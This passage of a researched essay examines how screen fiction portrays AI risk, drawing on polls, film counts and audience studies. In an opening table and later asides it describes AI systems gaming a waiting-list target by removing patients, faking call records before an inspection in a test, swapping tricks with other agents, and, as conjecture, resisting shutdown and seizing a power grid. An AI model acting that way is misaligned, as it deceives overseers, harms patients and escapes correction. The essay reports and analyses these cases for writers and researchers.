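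| A doctor blames climate change | Attribution studies of similar heat waves | Well supported, with a margin of error |
| A nurse says that summers like this will be normal when her daughter grows up | Climate projections | A forecast that depends on future emissions |
| An AI system shortens the waiting list by removing patients who miss a call | Tests in which AI systems meet a target in a way nobody intended | Invented, but engineers can reproduce the mechanism |
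| It fakes the record of its calls before an inspection | The faked records that Wijk and colleagues found | Has happened in a test, on a small scale |
| It swaps tricks with the systems at other hospitals | The agents' message board | Has happened in a test |
| It stops the staff from switching it off, then takes over the city's power supply | No real event | Conjecture |
| A doctor says that this is how humanity loses control | No real event or agreed method | Conjecture |

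The heat wave episode can end before it reaches the forecast and still be about climate change. If the AI episode stops at the last scene the writer can check, many viewers will take it for a story about a bad computer system, or about managers who care too much about targets, since hospitals have manipulated their waiting lists without AI. If the episode continues to the power supply, it goes beyond the evidence, and a sceptical viewer may stop believing the earlier scenes too.

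A writer could avoid this problem by having a character ask about the future instead of announcing it. Once the nurse has found the missing patients, she might ask the man who sold the system to the hospital what else it is used for. He could answer truthfully that the same model is helping to design its own successor. The audience would hear nothing false and would probably draw the conclusion for itself. Advisers could help most with the middle of such a story, where writers could draw on real incidents that few of them have heard of.

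### What a viewer could do next

Climate scripts can also show people doing something about the problem. Warner cites an experiment in which frightening pictures, such as a dried-up lake, made people feel that climate change was important but also powerless to stop it. Pictures of a cyclist and of a house with solar panels gave people the strongest sense that they could do something. A script can include a cyclist at almost no cost, though viewers who feel able to act may not cut their emissions.

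Small household choices can together reduce emissions. If a tenth of drivers gave up their petrol cars, emissions from those cars would fall by roughly a tenth. Chatbot users have little influence over the risk of AI catastrophe, because the few companies that build the most capable systems would probably carry on even if a tenth of users quit.

This difference is easy to overstate. Household habits can't stop climate change by themselves either, because the largest cuts in emissions depend on laws, power stations and public money. Critics regard the personal "carbon footprint", which the oil company BP helped to popularise, as a way of shifting the blame onto consumers. But the climate movement did find political actions that ordinary people could join and that would look good on screen. *Notes from the other existential risk* mentions school strikes, campaigns to make investors sell their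 shares in fossil fuel companies, and a group of elderly Swiss women who went to court.

Nearly all the useful choices viewers can make about AI are political or made at work. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have more power over AI companies than researchers do. Screenwriters can build scenes around these roles. A nurse can't regulate an AI company, but her hospital is a customer. A hospital committee that refuses to buy an AI system until somebody shows that staff can overrule it would make a decent scene, and real hospital staff could do the same. A script could also show an engineer declining to approve a test she thinks is unsafe, or a father asking a candidate for the state senate what she would do about chatbots.

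It is uncertain whether viewers would follow such examples, partly because they do not yet have much to join. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. The article also reports that in April somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about the existential risk from AI. Transformer argues that political organising gives frightened people something better to do, and that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect. One attack is too little to generalise from, but it is a reason for a frightening film to include somebody who acts sensibly and achieves something.

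### Whether the two kinds of harm compete for attention

Critics such as Kayser-Bril object that talk of catastrophe distracts from the damage AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into steps and questions several of them. One step is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk brought in money, it wouldn't follow that anybody stopped working on bias or fraud.

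The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were or how much they would matter, though not every experiment asked about all three.

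Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points in the first study, while the 0.12-point increase in the third was not statistically significant. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

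One result in the second study went the other way. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

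The experiments suggest that a film about AI catastrophe is unlikely to stop its viewers worrying about deepfakes. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, since participants read five headlines and answered straight away. Parliaments also have limited time to debate risks, even if individuals can rate every risk highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the results count against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Hoes was also careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

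Policy offers a little evidence on this. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, a few months after the most prominent warnings about extinction, and it dealt with discrimination, fraud and workers' rights as well as the dangers of very powerful systems. But the international summit Britain held a few days later concentrated on the most extreme risks.

Stories about AI catastrophe could crowd out stories about present harms on screen, even if they never made viewers less concerned about those harms. A medical series might do one AI episode in a season, and an episode about a system that takes over the city would then replace one about a scoring system that denies people treatment. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had a similar worry. The interviewee said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to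 talk about, but that this doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk.

#### From everyday worries to the larger one

Some advocates would begin with what people already worry about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

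A forced choice like this shows which message people prefer, but not whether the least popular one has any effect. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their work to AI, but they seldom saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That should worry anyone who plans to use jobs to interest people in AI risk. A drama in which a redundant accountant bravely learns a new trade would encourage viewers to see job loss as their own problem to solve.

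Transformer makes the fullest case for starting with everyday worries. It argues that fear of losing a job and fear of humanity losing control are both about powerful people imposing a technology that nobody else agreed to, so one can lead to the other. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, describes a family in Ohio to show how this might work. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. His teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and he doesn't know what for. His daughter at college wants to drop out and work in construction. Sherman was describing how to build a movement, but his example could also serve roughly as the first episode of a television series.

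Anton Leicht, the researcher who doubts that AI safety suits a broad coalition, expects the risk of catastrophe to be neglected in one. A movement that takes up everybody's complaints may win a ban on data centres or a law on children's chatbots, and then find that legislators consider the matter settled. Transformer answers that existential risk already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so it may need allies to be on the agenda at all. Neither side has much evidence. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, but their paper doesn't report whether reading about present harms makes people take catastrophe more seriously, as Transformer's argument requires. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test this either, and assume that pressure over jobs and children would produce rules that also reduce the larger risks.

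If everyday worries about AI do lead viewers to worry about losing control of it, it probably matters which ones a writer chooses. A story about a call centre that replaces its staff with AI gives viewers little reason to think about losing control, because the system does exactly what its owners want. A story about a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night is more promising, because nobody at the company asked for that, and his mother can call the company and ask why they couldn't stop it.

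## How much AI is already on screen, and what it shows

Robots have been film characters since *Metropolis* in 1927, and they are so common that asking Hollywood for more of them would seem odd. People usually support the claim that AI is everywhere on screen by listing famous films, but a few have tried to count how often it appears.

### One film in seven

The largest count of films with AI characters is *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from Stat Significant, a newsletter that applies statistics to popular culture. It used a model trained to read the Wikipedia summaries of more than 24,000 films, identify those with an AI character, and classify that character as a friend or foe of humanity. AI characters became more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and they now appear in nearly 15% of mainstream films. About half are villains, a proportion that has hardly changed in seventy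 years.

Multiplying the two figures gives 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so roughly one mainstream film in thirteen has a villainous AI. This is only an estimate, partly because Stat Significant gives no error rate for the model, and small errors can distort the result a lot when most films have no AI character. Suppose 10% of films had one. A model that found all of them but wrongly flagged one in twenty of the other films would flag 14.5% of all films.

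Probably far fewer than one in thirteen films are about AI catastrophe. The android in *Alien*, for example, is a villain, but he endangers only one ship's crew. The newsletter jokes that mainstream films give AI a 50% chance of seeking our annihilation, but the model classified only whether the character was hostile.

### Why 15% and 2.8% measure different things

Comparing this 15% with the 2.8% of scripts that contained a climate keyword doesn't show that AI is five times as common on screen, because the two figures were counted differently. Wikipedia plot summaries leave out passing remarks, so a sitcom character's complaint about a chatbot would count in a keyword search but not in a search of summaries. A keyword search can also miss AI characters. R2-D2 is plainly one, but a search of the *Star Wars* scripts for "artificial intelligence" would probably miss him. The two counts also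 cover different material, since about 85% of the scripts that Giaccardi and colleagues searched were television episodes and Stat Significant looked only at films.

The Climate Reality Check, with its 9.6% pass rate, is a slightly better match for the 15%, because it also measures what exists in a film's story. The gap between the two subjects then looks much smaller, but this comparison isn't fair either, because the check leaves out films set in space or the distant future, where many AI characters appear.

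The closest thing to a count of AI words in scripts comes from a study of medicine by the Norman Lear Center, which also produced the climate figure. *The Future is Now* (Korobkova, Giaccardi Vargas and colleagues, 2026) searched 53,508 English-language scripts from 2016 to 2022 for 41 terms connected with the future of medicine, including "clinical trial", "stem cell" and "neural network". Only 2.45% of the scripts contained any of them, even though the list was longer than the climate one and included everyday vocabulary for hospital dramas. Specialised terms are rare in scripts generally, so the 2.8% share for climate is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems.

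| Count | What it covered | What had to be there | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stat Significant | Wikipedia summaries of mainstream films, this decade | An AI character | Nearly 15% |
| Climate Reality Check | Popular films from 2013 to 2022 set on Earth in roughly the present | Climate change, and a character who knows about it | 9.6% |
| Giaccardi and colleagues | Film and television scripts, 2016 to 2020 | Any of 36 climate keywords | 2.8% |
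| Korobkova and colleagues | English-language film and television scripts, 2016 to 2022 | Any of 41 terms about the future of medicine | 2.45% |

Korobkova and colleagues also searched a year of scripted programmes, from December 2023, on the five main Spanish-language broadcast networks in the United States. "Inteligencia artificial" came up 74 times, accounting for 41% of all the mentions they found, compared with 51 times for "vaccine". A single telenovela, *El Amor No Tiene Receta*, supplied 13 of the 74. The researchers did not check whether each mention concerned medicine, so the 74 presumably include AI of every kind. In more than 1,300 Spanish-language Netflix films and episodes from 2024, the phrase came up only twice. These figures count mentions, not episodes, so they can't be converted into a percentage comparable with the 2.8%.

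A comparable count for AI would be fairly easy to make. The Lear Center's database holds transcripts of more than 132,000 television episodes and 35,000 films, and a researcher could search the same 37,453 scripts from 2016 to 2020 for a list of AI words. They would need to repeat the search for recent years, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022 and people now talk about AI at work and at home. Choosing the words would be harder. A search for "robot" would also find toys and vacuum cleaners, and "android" would find telephones, but leaving out both words would miss much of science fiction. The researcher should therefore read a sample of the results to see how many were really about AI.

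### What the AI characters are like

If half of AI characters are not villains, films portray AI more positively than complaints about *The Terminator* suggest. Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technologies at Arizona State University, assembled a collection of 169 films and concluded in 2026 that they were less dystopian than people suppose. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a study that found three kinds of story. AI is evil in stories about a threat and good in stories about liberation. It is harder to judge in stories about a relationship between an AI and a human. Romances in these stories fail, but friendships can recover when the human and the AI share a mission.

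*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) analysed 565 pages of synopses for 113 films about robots or AI, using software that groups passages with similar vocabulary. The software found six groups. The largest, with 27% of the classified text, had many words like "gun", "shoot" and "truck", and came mainly from films such as the *Terminator* series and *RoboCop*. Another group, with 22%, had words like "ship", "rebel" and "falcon", and came mostly from *Star Wars*, in which AI helps the heroes. The smallest, with 8%, had words like "president", "military" and "computer". It included *WarGames* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which the American government gives a supercomputer a role in defending the country.

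These percentages are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more. The software also can't detect whether a passage about a truck relates to AI. Still, a story about officials who fail to oversee a powerful system would mostly belong in the smallest group. The films that Peiro and colleagues use to illustrate that group were all released between 1968 and 1983.

They then sorted the groups by whether the AI is an individual or a system and whether it is for or against humanity, which gave four types of fictional AI. The hospital system that shortens its waiting list by removing patients doesn't fit any of them well. It is a system that harms people, but it is doing what it was built to do and isn't against anybody.

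Nearly all the AI characters in well-known films have minds much like ours. In a Culture Matters interview about a book on AI in film, its author said that every AI in the book had its own sense of self, with desires, ambitions and a moral code. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, looked at nine very popular films and found that rebellious AIs tend to be independent general intelligences in violent films, while stories in which AI helps care for people lean towards coexistence. Nine films are too few to establish a pattern, but the findings agree with what television writers say. Several of the writers Korobkova and colleagues interviewed, mostly from medical shows, expected AI storylines to be negative, in part because a story about a heroic doctor against an evil AI fits easily into the shows they already make.

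Written science fiction is similar. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton looked mainly at short stories from the past decade and found that writers were still asking whether a machine can feel, love or revolt. Few wrote about machine learning, in which a system picks up patterns from large amounts of data. Even Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" is about robots who build a space elevator and rebel. Walton is also unconvinced by Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a scientist wants to open up the brain of Klara, an artificial companion, to find out how it works. Klara narrates the whole book and explains herself rather well, whereas real models are hard to understand because nobody can easily translate their calculations into reasons.

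Walton mostly wants fiction to deal with present harms such as surveillance and inequality, and thinks stories of AI uprisings make those harms harder to see. For somebody worried about catastrophe, the same evidence points to a different gap, which is that a reader could get through many of these stories without learning that a system with no feelings might do something its makers never wanted.

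### A method for finding the missing stories

In *Untold AI* (2018), Christopher Noessel, a designer who writes about technology in science fiction, worked out a way to look for such gaps, the stories about AI that people ought to be telling but aren't. He began at a retreat in Norway, where he and eight other participants wrote every example of screen AI they could think of on sticky notes. He then added titles from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, bringing the total to about 120 films and television shows, from *Metropolis* to releases of 2017.

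For each show, he asked what a viewer might reasonably conclude about real AI. He found about 35 such conclusions, which he called takeaways, including "AI will be useful servants" and "AI will seek to subjugate us". He then read manifestos by groups concerned with the future of AI and condensed them into a list of what they urge people to do, which he called imperatives. For example, people should be able to correct or unplug an AI without retaliation, and AI should be free from bias.

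Noessel then matched the takeaways to the imperatives. For example, he linked "AI will seek to subjugate us" to the imperatives that AI should share our goals and should not do what we don't want. He set aside a few items that he didn't think needed a match, along with some takeaways that the Future of Life Institute had already called myths. The remaining takeaways with no matching imperative were "pure fiction", ideas about AI that appear in films but don't worry experts. The unmatched imperatives showed him which stories nobody was telling.

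He counted 12 takeaways as pure fiction. Of the imperatives, 22 appeared in the shows and 27 did not. Many of the missing ones concern oversight. He found no story about measuring what an AI can do to notice when it was becoming dangerous, or about a person's right to have a human review an AI's decision. Liability law and the effect of AI on jobs were missing too. He suspected that design and testing are too slow and repetitive to film well. A story about monitoring also has to explain the AI before explaining the monitor, although he thought police and courtroom dramas could do this.

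The method takes few resources, and anyone who disagrees with a match can change it and see what happens. By Noessel's count, films already cover the need for AI to share our goals, because any AI that tries to enslave humanity is a match, whether or not the film explains how the AI came to have the wrong goals. That is an obvious weakness for present purposes, and Noessel himself complains that bad AI on screen is usually bad for no reason or a silly one. The survey also leans heavily towards the United States, since American companies had a part in 103 of the 120 shows.

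A few shows had already depicted misalignment without malice by 2018. Noessel's takeaways included "AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways" and "AI will be an unreasonable optimizer", meaning one that pursues its goal far beyond what anybody wanted. Shows with these messages had average critics' ratings of 52% and 60%, against 93% for shows in which AI is truly alien. Each average is based on very few shows, so the ratings are weak evidence that critics dislike such stories. Even the tenth most common takeaway, that AI will suddenly develop feelings, had only ten rated shows.

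In Noessel's survey, about 74% of the shows had robots and 42% had AI without a body, including 16% that had both. AI about as intelligent as a human was far more common than superintelligence. Noessel points out that a human-level AI is easy to write because it is another character with one or two differences, whereas a superintelligence ought to outwit the heroes at every step, which would leave no plot. AI is also a convenient villain because hating it doesn't offend any country.

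Noessel later turned the matches into mock awards. *Untold AI video* explains that a film gained one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for each distracting myth, and that he multiplied the total by the film's rating from critics. One myth therefore cancelled five matches, which is harsh but would discourage an adviser from praising a film merely for mentioning many of the right subjects.

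### Myths that did not stay myths

Several of the takeaways that Noessel called pure fiction look less far-fetched in late 2026. He included stories about AI citizens because the consensus at the time was that general AI was a long way off. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and comfort someone after a divorce. No AI is about to stand for office, but people seriously debate whether such systems deserve any moral consideration, and a writer who takes up that question is no longer writing about the remote future.

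Noessel also dismissed a group of stories because he thought AI will mostly be what we program it to be. That was reasonable for older software, but machine learning works differently. As Walton explains, people choose the data and a measure of success, and an automatic process adjusts the connections inside the model until its results improve. Nobody writes the behaviour line by line, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to set up the message board they created in July 2026. Noessel was right to make fun of *Electric Dreams*, in which spilled champagne brings a computer to life, but the film's underlying idea, that a machine may start doing things its makers never planned, has turned out to be sound.

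The takeaway he liked least was that AI will learn to value life by spending time with us. He expected developers to program good goals from the start. In practice, they train models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on people's judgements of the answers, so whatever a model seems to value comes largely from us. But the confident assumption that it will pick up the right things because humans are lovable is still fiction.

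Noessel thought it hardly worth saying that AI can be copied and that copying multiplies any problem. The attack on Hugging Face made this point much more important, because around 700 agents running on just two models took part. Unlike one person's dangerous habit, a flaw in a model is present in every copy.

He was also doubtful about stories in which someone makes an AI copy of a human mind. One of his examples was the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back", in which a widow orders an imitation of her dead partner. There is now a "digital afterlife" industry, which is the subject of the documentary *Eternal You*, according to The Gospel Coalition. Its products imitate the dead using what they left behind, not by copying their brains, but its customers are in much the same situation as the widow.

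Other judgements have held up. An AI that is evil from the moment it is switched on is still a lazy invention, and so is one that longs to be human for no particular reason. Noessel also rejected the idea that people will always be able to spot an artificial human, and deepfakes that fool people support him. But at least four of his 12 judgements are partly out of date after eight years, so advisers who give writers lists of AI myths should date them.

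### Counting the theme that is missing

Viewers already see plenty of conscious, humanlike machines, a fair number of them murderous, so another one adds little. Nobody appears to have counted how often they see misalignment without malice, companies racing one another to build something they can't control, or an inspector who notices a problem and can't get anyone to stop. The small share of institutional stories in the films that Peiro and colleagues studied, and the gaps that Noessel found, suggest that such stories are rare, but this evidence is indirect and mostly concerns older films.

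Some recent releases may be filling the gaps. The Gospel Coalition describes *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) as the story of a man who arrives from the future to put AI safeguards in place before it is too late. The film of *Klara and the Sun*, released in October 2026, is partly about people whom AI replaces, according to *How Klara and the Sun warns of a future where humans compete* (Orlando, 2026). Eight years earlier, Noessel could find no story about AI and jobs. *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026) describes many films about technology villains. A film about reckless executives might come closer to the real worry than most robot films do, but Stat Significant's count would leave it out if it had no AI character.

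Advocates could therefore keep the mention count and change what it counts. The Climate Reality Check needs only two conditions, and a version for AI could have two as well:

1. An AI system does serious harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it.
2. A character realises that nobody intended the harm.

The hospital story would pass the test, but *Star Wars* would fail, as would any film whose AI simply hates people. *The Terminator* would be hard to classify, because Skynet was built for defence and attacks humanity to protect itself, but a test can still be useful with a few disputed cases. Separate questions could cover races between companies and failed oversight.

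A keyword search would not find these films, since a nurse who discovers that patients are missing has no reason to use the word "misalignment". People would have to judge the stories, as Korobkova and colleagues did for clinical trials. They searched for the phrase, took the 100 films and episodes that used it most, and spent two months training nine students to answer set questions about each one. In 24% of them, a trial was untrustworthy. The students agreed closely on whether anybody running a trial had lied (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on how trustworthy a trial was (0.64). So for AI films, it would be better to ask whether somebody gave the system its goal than whether it is misaligned.

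To have a good chance of detecting a rare theme's rise from 2% to 4% of films, researchers would need roughly 1,100 films from each period, which is a lot for students to watch. *Augmenting Content Analysis in the Era of Streaming Video* discusses using AI to study large collections of shows, since most scholars still work on a handful. AI would help here, but only as a first filter. Suppose 2% of 24,000 films had the theme, and a model found all 480 of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. That would add 1,176 false positives, more than twice the number of real ones, and someone would have to check every flagged film.

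The target would have to change too. Joyner's goal of half of all scripts makes sense for climate change, which affects nearly everyone's weather, but not for misalignment. Advocates could instead measure the share of films with AI that deal with misalignment. About one film in seven already has AI in it. The share would rise if a writer who already planned to include a dangerous machine gave it a better reason for being dangerous, and fall if another film added a killer robot without one.

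## What stories about AI do to audiences

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and only 11% were not concerned at all. People who want to change how films show AI usually believe that decades of killer-robot films have taught the public to treat the danger as a joke, but there is little sign of this in polls from the autumn of 2026.

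### How worried Americans are

AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in the same month. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and describes the loss of that control as "once the stuff of science fiction".

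The 73% figure is partly due to mild wording, since Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially" threaten human survival. When the polling company YouGov asked whether people were concerned that a technology will end the human race, 41% were, though a higher figure might have been expected because the question covered every kind of technology. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) addresses the effect of wording by comparing five surveys that asked different questions. More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five.

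The timing of Americans' growing concern about AI suggests that films had little to do with it. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Several films about menacing AI came out in 2023, but such films were not new, whereas ChatGPT had appeared only in November 2022. Opinion abroad also suggests that films have had little effect. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries, although people in many of those countries grew up with the same Hollywood films about robots.

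How much Republicans and Democrats in the United States differ over AI depends on the question. In June 2025 they were almost equally likely to feel more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 84 to 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents saw at least some risk to society. In a study by Clearer Thinking, politics had no significant effect on overall concern. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious. Climate change divides the parties far more. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called it a major threat to the country.

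| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is a major threat (Pew, 2022) | 78% | 23% | 55 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 51% | 50% | 1 |

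The partisan gap over AI may be growing. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this concern in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but is almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Maggio, the *Madam Secretary* producer, blamed partisanship for making people afraid to put climate change in scripts. In late 2026, writers can still have a character of either party worry about AI, but that may change.

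### What the public is short of

Climate change was rare on screen when Good Energy began, but AI is not rare there now. Viewers who already worry about AI don't need another character to tell them it might be dangerous. Joyner's argument for passing mentions could still apply if people underestimate how many others worry about AI. Pollsters could check this by asking people to guess how many do.

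Low priority is a bigger problem than low awareness. People can be very concerned about human survival when a pollster asks, yet not think about it between polls. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but they could say so without having to give anything up. Existential risk also came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test of messages.

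In a discussion at The Argument, a magazine that polls voters, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI matter more to the public and worried that the answer was a crisis. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, offered abortion as a parallel. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but the polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If AI is similar, a film might get people talking for a few weeks but still raise public concern less than one bad incident would.

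People also lack understanding, though the polls show this less directly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm by themselves. The majority view is reasonable, and many experts share it. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 74% knew that an AI system can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% had come across invented answers themselves.

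Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't prepare people to recognize misalignment. Someone who has learned to check a chatbot's facts might review a hospital waiting list that an AI has shortened, find every name correct, and miss the patients it removed. A film could teach audiences to notice this kind of failure, which a passing mention probably couldn't.

### The imagination gap

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) examined what people take from films by interviewing 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. They separately asked what the student expected to happen, so that Vicsek and Pinter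 could distinguish what people can imagine from what they believe.

The students found bad futures easy to picture, and described machine uprisings, robot dictatorships, and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third used film titles as shorthand, including one who simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of them had mentioned it. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

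The students found good futures harder to imagine than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare and safer countries but couldn't say much about how these would work, or they described robots that cook and clean, similar to the robot vacuum cleaners they already knew. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and think the students had hope but lacked stories to draw on.

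Only two of the students considered science fiction highly realistic, and only six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought that films exaggerate real problems, so something milder could well happen.

This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that *The Terminator* makes AI risk look silly. If that were true of these students, many of them should have rejected the idea of losing control of AI because they knew it from films. Most of them discounted the scenes of burning cities but still worried about losing control.

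The interviews do support weaker versions of the complaint. Students typically put the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away, too far off to seem to need attention today. Some of that distance may come from the interviewers, who had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, but the students looked beyond that range. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, though they offer this as an implication and didn't measure it.

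The interviews give more support to the other half of the case for correction, that films teach people to look for the wrong signs. The students' bad futures were full of sentient machines and revolts. Toning down such a story doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Somebody who treats *The Terminator* as an exaggeration may still expect a dangerous machine to hate people, although the danger that researchers describe doesn't involve hatred.

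Interviews with sixty students in one city can show how people reason about films, but not how common each kind of reasoning is. They also can't show that films caused the gap, since disasters may be easier to describe than contentment. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people need more hopeful stories, a view the organisers of the Blue Sky contest would welcome. The interviews equally support the need for stories in which people notice a dangerous system and stop it, because the students had plenty of material for picturing robots in charge but very little about how anyone might prevent that.

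### What surveys of viewers can show

Studies of larger groups mostly compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't. Pintér, one of the two researchers behind the Budapest interviews, reviews work in English up to 2025 in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026). He describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after Liang and Lee allowed for demographic differences. The relationship was moderate.

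That correlation could arise in several ways. Films may frighten people, but nervous people may also enjoy frightening films, and people interested in technology may both watch more science fiction and think more about what could go wrong. Such comparisons can easily mislead. In an older YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them, but this does not show that using AI tools makes people fear extinction.

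Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an early attempt to do better in 2018. They used a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans from 2013 to examine attitudes to autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. According to Pintér, they tested four ways in which science fiction might matter:

- Framing, meaning how the survey described the weapons.
- Priming, meaning whether people thought about science fiction just before answering.
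- Literacy, meaning how much science fiction people had watched.
- Messaging, meaning whether what they had watched was frightening or hopeful.

Framing and priming, which researchers can test by giving people different versions of a survey, made no significant difference by themselves. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were much more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had just been thinking about the genre. Viewers of frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were also more likely to oppose them than viewers of *Star Trek*.

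Viewers choose what they watch, so the last two results are again correlations. But the extra opposition among fans who had just been thinking about science fiction suggests that people draw on films when reminded of them. It doesn't suggest that fans of *The Terminator* treat killer robots as a joke. Young and Carpenter's subject was as close to the film as real policy gets, though, and the result may not extend to an unthreatening system that manages a waiting list.

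Other surveys have found less evidence that fiction changes opinions of AI. In a nationally representative American survey from 2022, Paul Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Support was higher among fans who followed technology news and lower among those who often talked about technology. Karim Nader and colleagues at the University of Texas used focus groups and an online survey to study AI in entertainment. When asked to describe AI in one word, 11% of participants mentioned a fictional AI such as R2-D2 or HAL. Participants rated *Black Mirror* the most realistic portrayal, at 56.9%, and considered most portrayals both positive and negative. These results show that some people readily think of fictional machines, but not that those machines changed anyone's opinion of real AI.

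Liang and Lee found that science fiction fans were more worried about AI than other people, while Brewer and colleagues found no simple relationship. These results count against the idea that films make people dismiss the danger, since fans would then be expected to worry less. Films could still have this effect if people who were already worried watched far more science fiction, but the effect would have to be small enough for that difference to hide it.

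Some scientists have accused fiction of making people too afraid of new technology, while some AI safety researchers accuse it of leaving them not afraid enough. Jenny Kitzinger, a British media researcher, argued in 2010 that scientists blamed science fiction to avoid addressing public fears about new technology, which she called the "sci-fi alibi". In an earlier study by Kitzinger and Emma Hughes, 20 British focus groups discussed stem cells, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but mostly as a joke, a criticism or a quick illustration. The scientists and the AI safety researchers both underestimate how well audiences can tell fiction from prediction.

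### Experiments with films and articles

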